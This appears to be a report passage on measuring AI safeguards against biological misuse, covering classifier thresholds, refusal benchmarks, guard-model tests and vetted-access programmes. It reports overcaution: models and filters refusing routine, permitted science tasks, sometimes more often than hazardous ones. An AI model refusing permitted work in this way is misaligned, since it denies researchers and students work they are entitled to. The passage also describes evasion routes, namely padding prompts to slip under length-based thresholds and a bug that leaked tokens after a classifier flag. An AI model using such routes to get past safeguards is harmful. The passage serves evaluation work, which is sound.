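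The school should check the chosen threshold on new prompts, and confirming a very low false alarm rate takes many of them. If a classifier flags none of 3,000 harmless prompts, the upper limit of the Wilson interval for its false alarm rate is still 0.13%. Lowering that limit to 0.05% takes about 7,700 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

### Terse and long prompts

One threshold may not suit prompts of every length. The other text in a long prompt can dilute a request and lower its score, while one sensitive word may determine most of a short prompt's score.

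A service can set a separate threshold for each length band, chosen to give the same false-positive rate in every band. This requires thousands of harmless test prompts per band. If the threshold is higher for long prompts, it also lets a pupil avoid detection by adding three paragraphs about sports day to a short request. The service can look for such padding by also scoring short segments of each prompt, but this causes more false alarms.

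If a short prompt such as "French Revolution causes" is ambiguous, the service can ask what the pupil wants, so that a harmless user has to send one more message rather than go without an answer.

### Independent tests of whole systems

Outside researchers usually can't test a company's classifiers separately from its main model. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes tests of a model, a configured system and a set of safeguards, because each supports different conclusions. The surrounding software can also affect test results. In the 2025 red-teaming, one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer.

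Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models with whatever safeguards their providers applied. Their benchmark has 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on the risky prompts, 96.4%, but answered only 76.3% of the permitted ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the risky prompts and almost none of the permitted ones.

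Refusal rates alone can therefore produce a misleading ranking, as *RefusalBench* (2026) argues. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 64.6% for the model Beam on the risky prompts, but warns that this rate doesn't measure the burden on legitimate users. *RefusalBench* uses Youden's J, which is the share of harmful prompts flagged minus the share of harmless prompts flagged, as in the jailbreak tests. On BioTIER, this gap is about 73 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and at least 75 for Grok 4.20, which refused only 80.2% of the risky prompts but answered over 95% of the permitted ones. Youden's J treats the two errors as equally serious, though, and a company worried about pandemics may reasonably prefer Sonnet's results despite the smaller gap.

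Marshall and colleagues tested four models again in July 2026, and three of them had changed substantially:

| Model | Risky prompts refused, May | Risky prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

None of Gemini's refusals came from a filter in Google's API in May, but nearly all of them did in July. The share of permitted prompts that Gemini answered changed by at most about two percentage points. Better screening can evidently catch many more risky prompts with few extra false alarms, at least when nobody disguises the prompts.

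BioTIER contains no jailbreaks or translated prompts. Its permitted prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than its risky ones, so a system could get part of its score by reacting to length or practical detail. The most cautious Claude models mainly refused permitted prompts on topics close to the boundary, which suggests their false alarm rate is lower on biology in general than on BioTIER.

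*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks with a hidden biological hazard, often in an attached data file. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous tasks. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

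The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the combinations. The researchers conclude that the systems react mainly to surface wording. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because it would also be high if the systems differed only in how strict they are. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence, since those tasks contain more words like "pathogen", which the hazardous tasks are worded to avoid.

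Most refusals came from the providers' filters. For example, the filter for GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. The researchers could not tell which kind of classifier was responsible. They also note that some developers may reasonably choose to refuse some of the routine tasks, so a refusal is a false alarm only if the developer's policy permits the task.

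### Testing the classifiers alone

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* examines input classifiers separately, testing six openly available guard models on 73 of these tasks with the data files pasted into the prompts. Llama Guard 4 caught the largest share of hazardous tasks, 76%, but also flagged 55% of the routine ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was no better than guessing, catching 24% of the hazardous tasks and flagging 28% of the routine ones.

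Shieldstral, a classifier from Mistral, tended to score routine tasks higher than hazardous ones. Its AUROC was 0.41, and LatchBio concludes that no threshold could make it useful. That conclusion holds for these results, but the sample is too small to establish that Shieldstral really ranks tasks backwards, because a classifier that scored tasks at random would get an AUROC at least this far from 0.5 about one time in five.

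Over repeated runs, Llama Guard 4 flagged routine tasks under its weapons category 34 times and hazardous ones 3 times. It flagged most of the hazards it caught as misuse of code, apparently because the prompts contained scripts or sequence files. The test is unusually hard for an input classifier, though, which has to recognise a hazard in raw biological data without software to analyse it.

### What the text can't settle

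In biology, the correct verdict can depend on who is asking, as with the dual-use proteins that BioSafe-Guard missed. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, so a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could send the same prompt.

Blocking a whole subject, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, avoids having to balance missed requests against false alarms, but it blocks many harmless requests. In a small self-published test, seconds0 gave the launch version 120 harmless exam questions, and it blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology. Anthropic reports that its revised classifier sends about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model, but its announcement doesn't include a detection rate or the remaining false positive rate.

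False alarms can also fall because the policy has become more permissive. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because the company now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities.

Access controls add information that the text lacks. Suppose the homework helper receives 100 identical requests for a sample essay "for a marking exercise", 40 from teachers and 60 from pupils who want to hand it in. If it allows them all, it misses 60 prohibited requests, and if it blocks them all, it raises 40 false alarms. Now suppose the school gives teachers verified accounts, and the helper allows the request only from those accounts. If 36 of the 40 teachers register and two pupils borrow a teacher's password, the helper raises four false alarms and misses two prohibited requests.

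Marshall and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for biology. Everyone would get answers to ordinary questions, verified scientists with institutional oversight would also get answers on dual-use research, and almost nobody would get the most dangerous information. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* also favours access for vetted researchers, with extra oversight wherever a company relaxes its restrictions. It recommends that companies report the safeguards for each version they offer separately, including false positive rates on harmless prompts.

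Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to offer some vetted researchers more access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply for advanced capabilities through a verification programme. Anthropic's general Fable models still block professional biology, according to *Expanding support for scientists*. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "create high friction for some researchers", but the programme is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. A scientist at a small laboratory or between jobs may have equally good reasons to ask but no way to qualify.

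Verification also has security problems. Marshall and colleagues point out that people share passwords and forge credentials, that some institutions supervise their staff less closely than others, and that proving who someone is doesn't show what they intend to do. One company's controls also have limited effect if other companies' models answer freely. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 risky prompts, although the researchers didn't check whether its answers were accurate enough to be useful.
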